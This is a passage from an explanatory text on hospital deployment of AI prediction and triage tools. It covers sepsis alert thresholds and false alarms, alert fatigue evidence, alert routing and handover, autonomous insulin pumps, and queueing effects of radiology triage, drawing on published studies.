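McNab and colleagues studied how general practitioners (GPs), nurses and receptionists in one Scottish health region dealt with patients who might have sepsis. They interviewed 22 staff and compared the answers with admission records. The output of all 14 main functions in their model varied.

Recording vital signs affected four later functions: the decision to admit the patient, the transfer, the message to the hospital and the hospital's own assessment. Out-of-hours clinicians recorded a complete set of six observations for 32 of 50 patients (64%) admitted with a suspected infection, but for only 10 of 29 (34%) admitted with suspected sepsis. One GP described visiting a man who was having chemotherapy and knowing at once that he needed to go to hospital. The GP took only his temperature and pulse. This saved time on the visit, but the GPs had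 not fully appreciated that hospital staff wanted the missing values. A prediction model using these records would have had less complete data for the patients doctors were most worried about.

The pattern did not hold during normal working hours, when complete sets were uncommon in both groups (11 of 76 with suspected infection and 2 of 11 with suspected sepsis). The daytime figures come from only eight of the 20 practices the researchers approached.

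The out-of-hours software had a template for recording observations, but clinicians used it for only 5 of the 50 patients with suspected infection. A GP explained that clinicians saw it back in the car, after they had made their decision. Any guidance it gave therefore came too late to help, like the alert on the constructed ward. The daytime template was more popular, and some practices had set up a shortcut to open it during the consultation.

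The interviews also revealed false assumptions about other people's work. GPs generally trusted receptionists to spot very ill patients, but receptionists said they had no training for it and struggled to ask questions on a busy Monday morning. The team considered having community nurses use early warning scores, but the nurses did not carry thermometers or oxygen monitors. Buying and maintaining the equipment became an extra function in the model. Out-of-hours clinicians also could not open the summary of a patient's usual health if a community nurse had referred the patient through the administrative phone line, so the health board changed its IT systems to fix this.

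The group decided not to measure how often GPs used early warning scores, because clinicians feared that compliance would be policed. Instead, hospital staff would ask for all the observations during the admission call. *Guideline developers are not the only experts* (Roland, 2018), a commentary on the study, describes the trade-off. Compulsory observations would reveal abnormal readings in some patients whom GPs would previously have sent home safely, leading to needless referrals. They would also catch sepsis in some patients who seemed well. A FRAM model can show both effects to everyone involved, but data on patients' outcomes are needed to determine which is larger.

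McNab, a GP in the region, did the interviews himself, so colleagues may have been guarded about their shortcuts. Nobody watched the work, and neither patients nor ambulance crews took part. The study ended with an improvement plan that the team had not yet evaluated.

### Large models and different analysts

FRAM models can grow too large to use. Sujan and colleagues describe a 64-function model of a neurosurgical unit in southern Europe. The model involved 23 participants and took 320 person-hours over about two months. The researchers needed a computer simulation to work out which couplings mattered most, and showed staff only simplified extracts. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* raises the concern that clinicians without FRAM experience may not understand the diagrams.

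Analysts can limit a model's size by using background functions or by keeping the whole model at one level of detail. A newer FRAM book from Routledge has a chapter on small models in healthcare. For a hospital, modelling the hour around one alert makes more sense than modelling the whole sepsis pathway. Hollnagel published the first version of FRAM more than 20 years ago, which weakens the claim in *Strengths & Weaknesses*, on the method's website, that FRAM seems slow and difficult only because it is new.

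The results also depend on the analyst. In a Scottish study of why dentists did not apply fluoride varnish to children's teeth more often, two researchers independently assigned pieces of the data to functions and agreed on 84%. That is good agreement, but they were coding the same data to the same model, so it doesn't show that two teams starting from scratch would find the same problems. Hollnagel writes that the method itself ensures a complete model. This seems too strong, because the software can flag an aspect that has no partner but can't detect a function that no member of staff mentioned.

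Practitioners disagree about what a FRAM model represents. Sujan and colleagues distinguish "computational" from "reflexive" FRAM. Computational users treat the model as a reasonably objective description of the system, and may put numbers on the variation. They expect different analysts to produce similar models. Reflexive users treat the model as an interpretation of what particular people said about their work, so two analysts can reasonably give different accounts. Sujan and colleagues accept both uses, as long as analysts are clear about which one they have chosen.

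The reflexive position is reasonable when the aim is to get nurses, doctors and managers to understand one another's work. It helps less when a hospital must decide whether a tool is safe to switch on, because whether an alert reaches someone in time is a question of fact. Analysts can settle many disagreements of this kind by measurement. If one believes that charting runs an hour late and another believes ten minutes, they can time the delay.

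A more serious weakness is that the last step gives little guidance on what to do. Sujan and colleagues call it "significantly underspecified". A study in a surgical emergency unit produced suggestions such as breaking down professional and hierarchical barriers, which is sensible but hard to act on. A study of blood sampling in four Scottish hospitals led to seven proposed improvements, but the hospitals did not fully carry them out because staff and priorities changed. Three of the five studies in the review had no data on actual improvements.

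It is also unclear how much the modelling adds to the interviews. The review concedes that simply asking dentists what stopped them applying varnish might have led to similar recommendations. McNab and colleagues reply that their model let them combine interviews with records and see the system as a whole. Neither study compared its results with those from interviews alone. A good interviewer could probably have found at least the IT fault with the patient summaries without a model.

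### FRAM studies of AI tools

Researchers have published few, if any, FRAM studies of AI tools already in routine clinical use. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a 2026 paper on infusions in a veterinary hospital, lists what researchers have studied with FRAM in human healthcare. The list includes medication, diagnosis, sepsis, medical devices, handovers and discharge, but not AI.

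The closest related work is about tools that hospitals do not yet have. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for developers of medical AI, considers an autonomous pump that controls a patient's blood sugar in intensive care. A developer who used FRAM would look at whether the pump gives the right dose of insulin and also at how it communicates with nurses, doctors and the patient record.

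Stabenow, Jurosch and colleagues (2026), in *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, used FRAM to work out what a robot would need to do to help change wound dressings. They observed 28 dressing changes on a surgical ward in Munich. The human assistant often waited briefly beside the person treating the wound, then handed over materials without speaking, and rarely interrupted to ask questions. A robot that acted only on spoken requests would therefore miss much of what a good assistant does, and its designers would not have learned this from a written procedure for changing a dressing.

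Hospitals have also used FRAM to examine other changes before making them. In *Where the rubber meets the road*, Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015) tested whether it could identify the parts of draft intensive care guidelines that conflicted with the way staff already worked. A hospital could check a planned alert the same way. Because nobody has shown how well FRAM predicts trouble with AI, the hospital should write down the model's predictions before launch, for example that alerts between 7.15 and 8 p.m. will wait the longest for an answer. It can then compare them with the alert log after a few weeks of use.

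## Setting alert thresholds that staff can keep up with

A hospital can fix late charting and misdirected alerts and still send staff more alerts than they can check. For example, the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model is clearly better than the first, but most of its alerts are still false.

Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters (each an emergency visit or hospital stay) at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on. They counted an encounter as sepsis if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics for a suspected infection and the patient's organs were working less well than before. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

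| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, counting each encounter once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to evaluate per case of sepsis within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
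| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

On the same patients, the first version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%. With the second version, at least 74% of flagged patients at each site still did not have sepsis.

The results may slightly overstate the model's performance, because staff could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that made a patient count as septic. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch and all four sites had already been using the first version. The study's definition of sepsis also leaves out anyone who never received cultures and antibiotics, so it could not count patients whom both the model and the clinicians missed.

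### What 1,000 encounters produce

MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC. Of every 1,000 encounters there, 18 involved sepsis and 982 did not. With a sensitivity of 60%, the model flags 11 of the 18 and misses 7. With a specificity of 96%, it also flags 4% of the 982, which is 39 people. Staff therefore check 50 patients to find 11 with sepsis. (These rounded figures give a PPV of 22%, slightly above the published 20%.)

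Most of the alerts are false because so few patients have sepsis. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 38 true alerts and 37 false ones. But hospitals with more sepsis tend to have sicker patients, and it is harder to tell which of them have sepsis. Oregon's specificity was 88%, so its 38 true alerts came with 112 false ones.

The same sensitivity can produce very different workloads at different hospitals. MetroHealth and Michigan each had about 270 encounters a day during the study, but at 60% sensitivity, the model would flag about 13 patients a day at MetroHealth and 51 at Michigan. Michigan would therefore need several times as much staff time to check every flagged patient.

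The 60% also overstates how many septic patients get a warning. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 20% of cases at MetroHealth and 30% at Michigan. If they are included, the model gave advance warning of about 48% of cases at MetroHealth and 42% at Michigan.

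### Counting patients or counting scores

The PPVs above count each encounter once, but patients received a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical Michigan patient had 93 scores. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, PPV fell to between 2% and 4%, which is the source of the 24 to 69 alerts per true case.

Suppose a model scores two patients every 15 minutes. The first has scores above the alert threshold from 6 a.m. and becomes septic at 4 p.m. The second has scores above the threshold for 24 hours and never develops sepsis. If we count one alert per patient, one of the two alerts is true, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 50%. If we count every high score, the first patient has 40, of which only the last 16 are true because they fall within four hours of sepsis, and the second has 96 false ones. For the same model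 and patients, PPV is now 16 out of 136, or 12%.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* measured the difference between counting patients and counting predictions in 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently, scoring live patients without showing staff the results. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, PPV was 14.5% counting patients and about 4% counting predictions, or 6 and 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC was 0.86 counting patients and 0.62 counting predictions.

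Part of the fall came from the time periods the patient count covered. For patients with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and left out any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alert, because they stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

When a hospital is choosing between two tools, counting the patients each one flags can understate the difference in how many alerts staff will receive. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) compared a new model with the existing warning tool in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. When both caught the same share of emergencies, the old tool flagged 1.6 times as many admissions per true case as the new one, but it produced more than three times as many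 alerts because it kept flagging the same children.

The number of patients flagged and the number of high scores only approximate how many alerts a nurse receives. The patient count is closer if each patient can trigger only one alert, and the score count is closer if a pop-up returns whenever the score is high. A hospital can instead apply its planned alert rules to stored scores and count how many alerts would have reached each staff member on each shift.

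### What researchers have measured about alert fatigue

The Boston researchers wrote that 24 false alerts for every true one would probably be unsustainable. They may well be right, but their model ran silently, so they had no staff responses to measure. Alert counts measure the burden on staff, but showing alert fatigue requires evidence that staff respond less as that burden grows.

Many papers cite override rates, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, as evidence that clinicians have stopped paying attention, but many overrides are appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts and found override rates from 46% to 96%. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. A doctor who dismisses a warning because her patient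 has taken the drug safely for years is paying attention. But all five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

The override rate was even higher in a more recent study, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. However, prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. The study could not establish whether they were dismissing alerts out of habit or whether the allergy records were just as unreliable for serious reactions.

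*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea more directly. The study analysed 1.27 million reminders, for example about vaccines or overdue tests, sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats.

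The same study found no effect from the number of patients a clinician saw. It also found no sign that people grew tired of a new reminder over time, although it could follow only six new reminders. Other studies had different results on both alert volume and time. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a trial in which the response rate for one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

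The evidence is therefore stronger for harm from repeated alerts and from several alerts at once than for general alert fatigue. It is still observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may have had patients for whom the reminders were less useful. It also comes from reminders and prescribing alerts, which differ from a warning that a patient may be dying.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, adds possible reasons from staff. Participants said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for another purpose. One reported no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. A questionnaire asking only about fatigue would miss that problem.

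### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces alerts but misses more cases. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second Epic model silently for five and a half months at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in the Boston area. A threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of the 198,494 encounters, with a PPV of 11.4%. A higher threshold caught 60% of cases, with a PPV of 20%.

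Across the nine hospitals, the lower threshold would flag about 250 patients a day, 29 of them with sepsis. The higher one would flag about 104, 21 of them with sepsis. The higher threshold would spare staff 146 checks a day, but the model would miss eight more cases, or one for every 18 or 19 checks avoided. Clinicians would recognise some of those cases unaided. Whether the higher threshold is worthwhile depends on how long a check takes and what else staff would do with the time.

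No threshold eliminated false alerts at Mass General Brigham, where PPV never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. A single threshold also suits some departments better than others, because the model was best at separating patients by risk in the emergency department and worst in intensive care, where almost everyone has abnormal results. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at a score of 18 instead of 9, but 36% of them would still reach 18.

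Catching each additional case usually takes more alerts than catching the last. Mehta and colleagues simulated their model's alerts for events such as resuscitation or an unplanned breathing tube, using two years of admissions to the Philadelphia unit. In a unit of 100 beds, the model needed about 3 alerts a day to warn of 38% of events, 10 a day for 66% and 20 a day for 80%. Going from 10 to 20 alerts a day therefore adds roughly 85 alerts for each extra event caught, compared with about 9 per event at the strictest setting, 3 a day.

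Hospitals that reduce the alert burden on staff accept some missed cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where an earlier screening process had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The team chose a cutoff for its new model that was intended to avoid alert fatigue. At that cutoff, the model caught 76% of cases, just short of the team's 80% target.

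A hospital can set its alert threshold by starting from what its staff can handle rather than from a point on an accuracy curve. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 proposal for an intensive care tool, recommends agreeing an alert budget with the clinical team before training the model. In its example, a tool scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and at a PPV of 20% about five of them need no action. If staff will accept only two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of scores can trigger one. If they also want at least one alert in three to be useful, PPV must be at least 33%.

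An alert budget makes the workload explicit, but it doesn't protect patients who score below the threshold. The hospital should look up how many cases the model would miss at that threshold, and be prepared to add staff or reject the model if the number is too high.

### Silencing repeat alerts

Repeated alerts seem to cause much of the harm, so an obvious remedy is to silence alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at all four health systems. It substantially reduced the total number of alerts, but PPV stayed low. Silencing removes true and false repeats alike, and doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

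Muting alerts for a period after each one can also hide later, correct alerts. In the Boston study, 13.6% of predictions made in a patient's first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The researchers think early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, blocked later alerts that would have been correct.

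For example, a patient arrives at 8 a.m. with a fast pulse and triggers an alert. The doctor finds no infection and dismisses it. At 11 a.m. the patient gets worse and the score rises sharply, but the system sends no other alert until 4 p.m. In the Boston hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, so a pause in alerts that starts soon after admission covers much of the most dangerous period. The real loss may be smaller than the AUROC indicates, since a doctor who has seen the first alert may watch the patient more closely, but a simulation can't show whether she does.

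A hospital could silence alerts for a shorter time, or end the silence early if the score rises by a set amount or an important new result arrives. It can test each rule on stored scores, recording the number of alerts and how long each septic patient would have waited for one. It should also check that staff can use the silencing function. At Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, a sepsis alert in intensive care kept returning unless the nurse completed a screening form exactly as designed, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (2024). Routine respiratory treatments also set off about 15% of the alerts there. Correcting that trigger would be safer than silencing the alerts, because it would remove false alerts without blocking later alerts for the same patient.

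### Pop-ups, flags and lists

A pop-up makes users respond before they can continue, while a passive display, such as a coloured flag or a list of high-risk patients, lets them keep working. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) reports interviews with clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who wanted more passive displays. They suggested flags, alerts they could postpone, and batches of alerts they could review when they had time.

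Staff learn of a risk later from a passive display, so it suits tools that give plenty of warning. When the new model in Philadelphia was set to catch 80% of events, its alerts came a median of 10 hours ahead, which gives staff a fair chance to discuss a child at one of the unit's twice-daily meetings. At Emory, half of the correctly flagged patients became septic within 1.9 hours, so a list that staff reviewed every 12 hours would be too late for most of them.

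There is little direct evidence on which display works better for sepsis alerts. *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems* (2016) randomly assigned alerts to appear in the record or go to a pager. Clinicians were slow to acknowledge both kinds, taking a median of 169 minutes in the record and 102 minutes by pager. The trial stopped early after only 48 alerts, and the difference could be due to chance.

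A hospital can put patients with moderate scores on a list and interrupt staff only for very high scores. A named person then needs to read the list at set times.

### Tuning the model to the hospital

Hospitals can retrain Epic's second model on their own records. When an analysis of mostly older Epic models found modest performance, a company spokesperson replied that the current sepsis model includes this feature and that Epic advises customers to validate models locally, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026).

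Tuning probably helps, but the studies do not show by how much. Wong and colleagues studied four sites, all of which had tuned the model. Mass General Brigham had also tuned it, and the AUROC there was 0.84, counting every prediction and using an eight-hour horizon. The other Boston study used the untuned version and got 0.62. The two Boston teams calculated AUROC differently and had different patients, so tuning may explain only part of the gap. A fair test would run both versions on the same patients.

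To tune the model, Mass General Brigham had to match each input to its own records, and it used about 250,000 past encounters for training. A small hospital may not have enough sepsis cases to tune the model well. After tuning, a hospital also has to choose the threshold again, because a score of 30 may no longer indicate the same risk. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had far fewer alerts but missed more than 40% of cases.

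### When a low PPV is acceptable

A low PPV can be reasonable if checking a patient is quick and missing sepsis may kill the patient. If each check takes five minutes, 50 checks at MetroHealth would take about four hours and find 11 patients with sepsis, or about 23 minutes for each patient found. Few hospital activities find a life-threatening condition in so little staff time. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, linked alert systems to a 19% lower risk of death, though this does not prove that the alerts saved lives.

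Dutta and colleagues quantified the trade-off with decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of true alerts against the harm of false ones. A clinician who would check anyone with at least a 5% chance of sepsis accepts up to 19 needless checks for each true case, while one who acts only at 25% or above accepts up to three. The model was useful only at low thresholds, where a false alert does little harm.

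The argument therefore depends on what staff do after an alert. If a nurse looks at the patient and repeats the vital signs, a false alert takes a few minutes. If staff give antibiotics on the alert alone, nearly eight patients would get unnecessary treatment for each one with sepsis, at the 11.4% PPV in Dutta and colleagues' study. Even short checks add up quickly if alerts repeat. At 69 alerts per true case, staff making five-minute checks would spend almost six hours finding one patient.

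Clinicians at Brigham and Women's partly agreed with the argument. They told Khan and Schnipper that they could tolerate false positives for serious conditions such as sepsis. But they rarely found the sepsis pop-ups accurate or learned anything new from them. One said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Only 15 of the people interviewed were clinicians who received the alerts, and very few of those invited took part, so their views may not be typical.

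The hospital's committees tended to approve too many alerts, partly because they feared a safety incident or a citation from inspectors. An information systems manager considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. Khan and Schnipper also cite a health system where inpatient pop-ups appeared 53,106 times a month and took clinicians about 71 hours. That is about five seconds per alert, enough time to dismiss it but not to check a patient for sepsis.

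The case for a low PPV depends on staff continuing to check patients as alerts increase. Suppose staff at MetroHealth respond to 90% of the 50 alerts and reach 10 of the 11 septic patients among them. If the hospital then lowered the threshold, doubling the alerts and raising the number of true ones to 13, but staff responded to only 70%, they would reach nine. These response rates are invented, but a hospital can measure its own by recording how often flagged patients get a proper check before and after it changes the threshold.

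## Deciding who acts on an output and which patients wait longer

Staff can leave a correct alert unanswered even on a ward that gets only a few a day, because each of them may expect somebody else to deal with it. Before launching the tool, the hospital has to decide who receives each output, when they receive it, what they are allowed to do about it, who takes over if they don't respond, and what the next shift needs to know.

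*The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* (2026), a position paper, argues that accurate AI tools often fail because hospitals don't explicitly decide things like who acts on an output and which patients wait longer, so staff acknowledge alerts only to dismiss them, or work around the tool. The paper reinterprets 12 published deployments this way. The explanation may fit those cases, but that doesn't show that clearer decisions would have prevented the failures.

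Suppose a patient on a surgical ward has a chest scan at 6.30 p.m., and ten minutes later an AI tool correctly flags a blood clot in the lung. She needs a drug to stop the clot growing. The table shows how each vague decision could delay the drug.

| Decision | How the correct flag gets lost | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | It appears on a list that four radiologists share, and each assumes another has opened it | One named radiologist per shift owns all flagged chest scans |
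| When it arrives | The tool sends its results in a batch at 8 p.m. | The tool sends each flag as soon as it finishes the analysis |
| What the recipient may do | The radiologist confirms the clot but cannot prescribe, and leaves a message at the ward desk | The radiologist phones the ward doctor, who can start treatment before the written report |
| Who takes over | The radiologist is doing a biopsy and cannot answer | After ten minutes the flag goes to a second radiologist |
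| What passes to the next shift | Somebody opened the scan at 7.55, so the list shows it as read and the night radiologist skips it | The flag stays open until the ward doctor has the result |

Deciding who should receive a tool's output is difficult because the people with the authority to treat are often the hardest to reach. Duke sent its sepsis alerts to a nurse who monitored them and phoned the doctor. A hospital can also give the staff who are available more authority. For example, it could let ward nurses take blood cultures after a sepsis alert without waiting for a doctor, who would still decide about antibiotics.

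The hospital should also check whether an alert disappears from everyone else's screen when one person dismisses it. If a trainee can clear it for the whole team with one click, the next shift may never know about it. A safer system records separately that someone has seen the alert, what they decided, and whether the treatment has happened. A nurse going off duty can then report "alert seen at 7.10, doctor wants a repeat blood test at 9" instead of "sepsis alert dealt with". The incoming nurse needs those details whether a colleague or an AI tool writes the handover summary.

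### How long to wait before calling someone else

The time staff have to answer an alert should depend on how long treatment takes to arrive. At Emory, the second Epic model gave a median warning of 1.9 hours, or 114 minutes. On a ward where the doctor takes 20 minutes to arrive and the antibiotics another 45, that leaves 49 minutes for somebody to answer the alert. If the patient's nurse has 15 minutes before the alert goes to the nurse in charge, who has another 15 before it goes to the doctor, 19 minutes remain. Patients with less warning than the median might still get their antibiotics too late. If the alert goes to only one person, all 49 minutes could easily pass without an answer, judging by how slowly clinicians acknowledged pages in the sepsis alert trial.

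When unanswered alerts go to a second recipient, that person also receives false ones. At MetroHealth's accuracy, 50 alerts include 11 true ones. If the first recipient leaves 15 of the 50 unanswered, with the same mix of true and false, the second gets about three true alerts and 12 false ones. If this happens every week, the hospital should reduce the first recipient's workload before adding a third person to the chain.

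The software also needs an up-to-date record of who is on duty, or it will fail as the hospital chatbot did when it lost the current rosters. A hospital can check this by sending test alerts at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and during a shift change, and timing the replies.

### When a machine hands control to a clinician

A machine that treats the patient itself needs even clearer arrangements. Autonomous infusion pumps adjust a drug's dose without waiting for a nurse. In intensive care, for example, one could control a patient's blood sugar by varying the flow of insulin. A 2022 University of York report on these pumps sets out four questions about the handover from machine to clinician: when it should happen, to whom, what should be handed over and how.

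The pump has to hand over to the nurse while there is still time to act. If blood sugar is 5 mmol/L and falling by 0.05 mmol/L a minute, it will reach 4, a common lower limit, in 20 minutes. A pump that waits until 4.2 leaves the nurse four minutes. But if it hands over at every small dip, she may learn to finish other jobs before she responds.

The patient's own nurse may be on a break or helping to turn another patient, so the pump's call has to reach someone who is free and allowed to change the dose. But if nurses are not allowed to leave their own patients, as in the English intensive care unit, answering a call to "any available nurse" could break that rule.

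The nurse needs the reason for the handover, the current dose, the recent readings and any changes the pump has already made. If a sensor has failed, she should measure the blood sugar herself. If the blood sugar is falling despite a lower dose, she may need to give glucose at once.

When a pump hands control of the dose to a nurse, its alarm must stand out from the others around the bed, and the nurse must be able to tell whether she or the pump is in control. If she silences the alarm thinking that the pump will carry on, but the pump is programmed to treat this as her agreement to take over, nobody is controlling the dose, even though both have followed their instructions.

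The pump also has to do something while it waits for an answer. It could continue the last dose, reduce it or stop. If blood sugar is falling, more insulin would lower it further, so stopping is usually safer. But if the pump gives a drug that supports blood pressure, stopping could be fatal within minutes. The hospital therefore needs to choose a fallback for each drug and each reason for handing over, and decide how long each fallback can safely last.

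An AI tool that only gives advice can't withhold a dose, but it can still affect how long patients wait. When a tool sorts scans for a radiologist, each patient's wait depends on where the tool places their scan in the list.

### A reading list with and without AI

Many hospitals still read scans in order of arrival, and the urgency labels from requesting doctors are often incomplete or ambiguous, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. Triage software looks for signs of an urgent disease and moves the scans it flags to the front of the queue. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where they work, had cleared more than 87 such devices, most of which detect a single disease.

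If a radiologist reads some scans sooner, others wait longer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how much longer. Suppose one radiologist takes an average of ten minutes per scan and a new scan arrives every 12.5 minutes on average, so she is busy 80% of the time. Scans still wait because they arrive at random, sometimes in clusters. If she reads them in the order they arrive, the mean wait is 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 40 minutes.

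Now suppose AI flags a fifth of the scans. The radiologist finishes the scan in front of her, then takes any flagged scans before the rest. The calculation has three steps:

1. A new scan has to wait an average of 8 minutes for her to finish the current one. There is an 80% chance that she is reading, and if she is, she needs ten more minutes on average.
2. Flagged scans take up 16% of her time. A newly flagged scan also waits behind earlier flagged ones, so its mean wait is 8 ÷ (1 − 0.16), or about 9.5 minutes.
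3. An unflagged scan waits behind everything already in the list and any flagged scans that arrive before its turn. Its mean wait is 8 ÷ [(1 − 0.16) × (1 − 0.8)], or about 48 minutes.

The average over all patients is still 40 minutes. The AI has not reduced the total waiting, only shared it out differently.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 scans show bleeding in the brain, and that the AI flags nine of these and 11 scans without bleeding. The nine patients wait about 9.5 minutes each. The tenth, whose bleed the AI missed, waits 48 minutes, about 8 minutes longer than without the AI. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) include missed cases when they calculate a device's average benefit. By that method, the ten patients wait an average of 13 minutes, 27 fewer than without the AI. That average is fair, but a hospital that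 looked only at it wouldn't notice that one of the ten waited longer because of the AI.

The effect depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is.

| Share of time she is busy | Mean wait without AI | Flagged scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 11 minutes | 110 minutes |

The alert threshold also affects how long patients wait. In the 80% example, if the AI flagged two-fifths of scans instead of one-fifth, patients whose scans weren't flagged would wait 59 minutes instead of 48.

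These figures assume random arrivals at a steady average rate, one radiologist, and reading times that follow an exponential distribution, in which most reads are short and a few are very long. They also assume that flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read on average, the AI adds no delay, and nobody else changes the order. If every read took exactly ten minutes, all the waits would halve. Real departments have busy mornings, several radiologists, and doctors who phone to ask for a scan to be read next, so a hospital should check the figures against its own records before relying on them.

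The radiologist might also interrupt a read whenever the AI flags a new scan, as Thompson and colleagues assumed, because manufacturers design many devices for immediate reading. Flagged scans would then wait about 2 minutes on average and the rest about 50, including the time when their reads are interrupted. This assumes that she can resume exactly where she left off, which seems optimistic when she is looking for a small abnormality.

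### Urgent patients whom the tool was not built to find

The patient with the missed bleed waits longer because of a model error, but patients can also wait longer when the AI is right. For example, a tool that looks only for blocked arteries in the brain should not flag a scan that shows bleeding, so the patient with the bleed goes behind everyone the tool did flag, including the false positives. This is an interaction hazard because even a perfectly accurate tool would make that patient wait longer.

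Mastrianni and colleagues simulated this situation with one radiologist who was busy 80% of the time and took 30 minutes per scan. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries, patients with one type of bleed waited up to about 15 minutes longer on average. When the tool flagged more false positives, the delay rose to about 50 minutes, and the patients with blocked arteries also lost some of their benefit.

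If a hospital adds a second tool that looks for bleeding, it must decide whether to read all flagged scans first, in order of arrival, or to rank them by disease. Mastrianni and colleagues found that ranking the diseases generally saved more time for patients with the top-ranked one but delayed the others further. They put blocked arteries first as an example. A hospital should ask its stroke doctors and neurosurgeons to agree on the order instead of accepting the software's default.

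The list should also distinguish a scan the AI has cleared from one it has not analysed. If an upload fails, as happened in the Danish tests of Apollo, software that shows only flagged and unflagged scans could send an urgent patient to the back without any assessment. A limit on waiting would protect both her and the patient with the missed bleed. For instance, any scan that had waited an hour could move to the front, which would delay the flagged patients slightly.

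### Reading times in working departments

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared reporting times before and after the University of Chicago introduced a triage tool for lung clots. Of the 11,252 chest scans analysed from 2018 to 2022, 1,683 showed a clot. In those cases, the mean time from the end of the scan to the first report fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes during working hours, a drop of 22.2 minutes (confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). On nights, weekends and holidays it fell by only 2.8 minutes, which could be due to chance.

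Their queueing model predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them. The difference arose mainly because scans arrived more often during the day. The prediction assumed three radiologists, and with four the model gave almost no saving in working hours. The records did not show how many radiologists were available at any moment, though colleagues said it was typically three or four. This uncertainty weakens the support that the match with the observed times gives the model.

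The before-and-after comparison has other weaknesses. Most of the period with AI fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when demand and staffing may also have changed. The team also had to discard 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans because their completion times, which staff entered by hand, were later than their report times. And the study reported times only for patients with clots, so it cannot show how much longer other patients waited.

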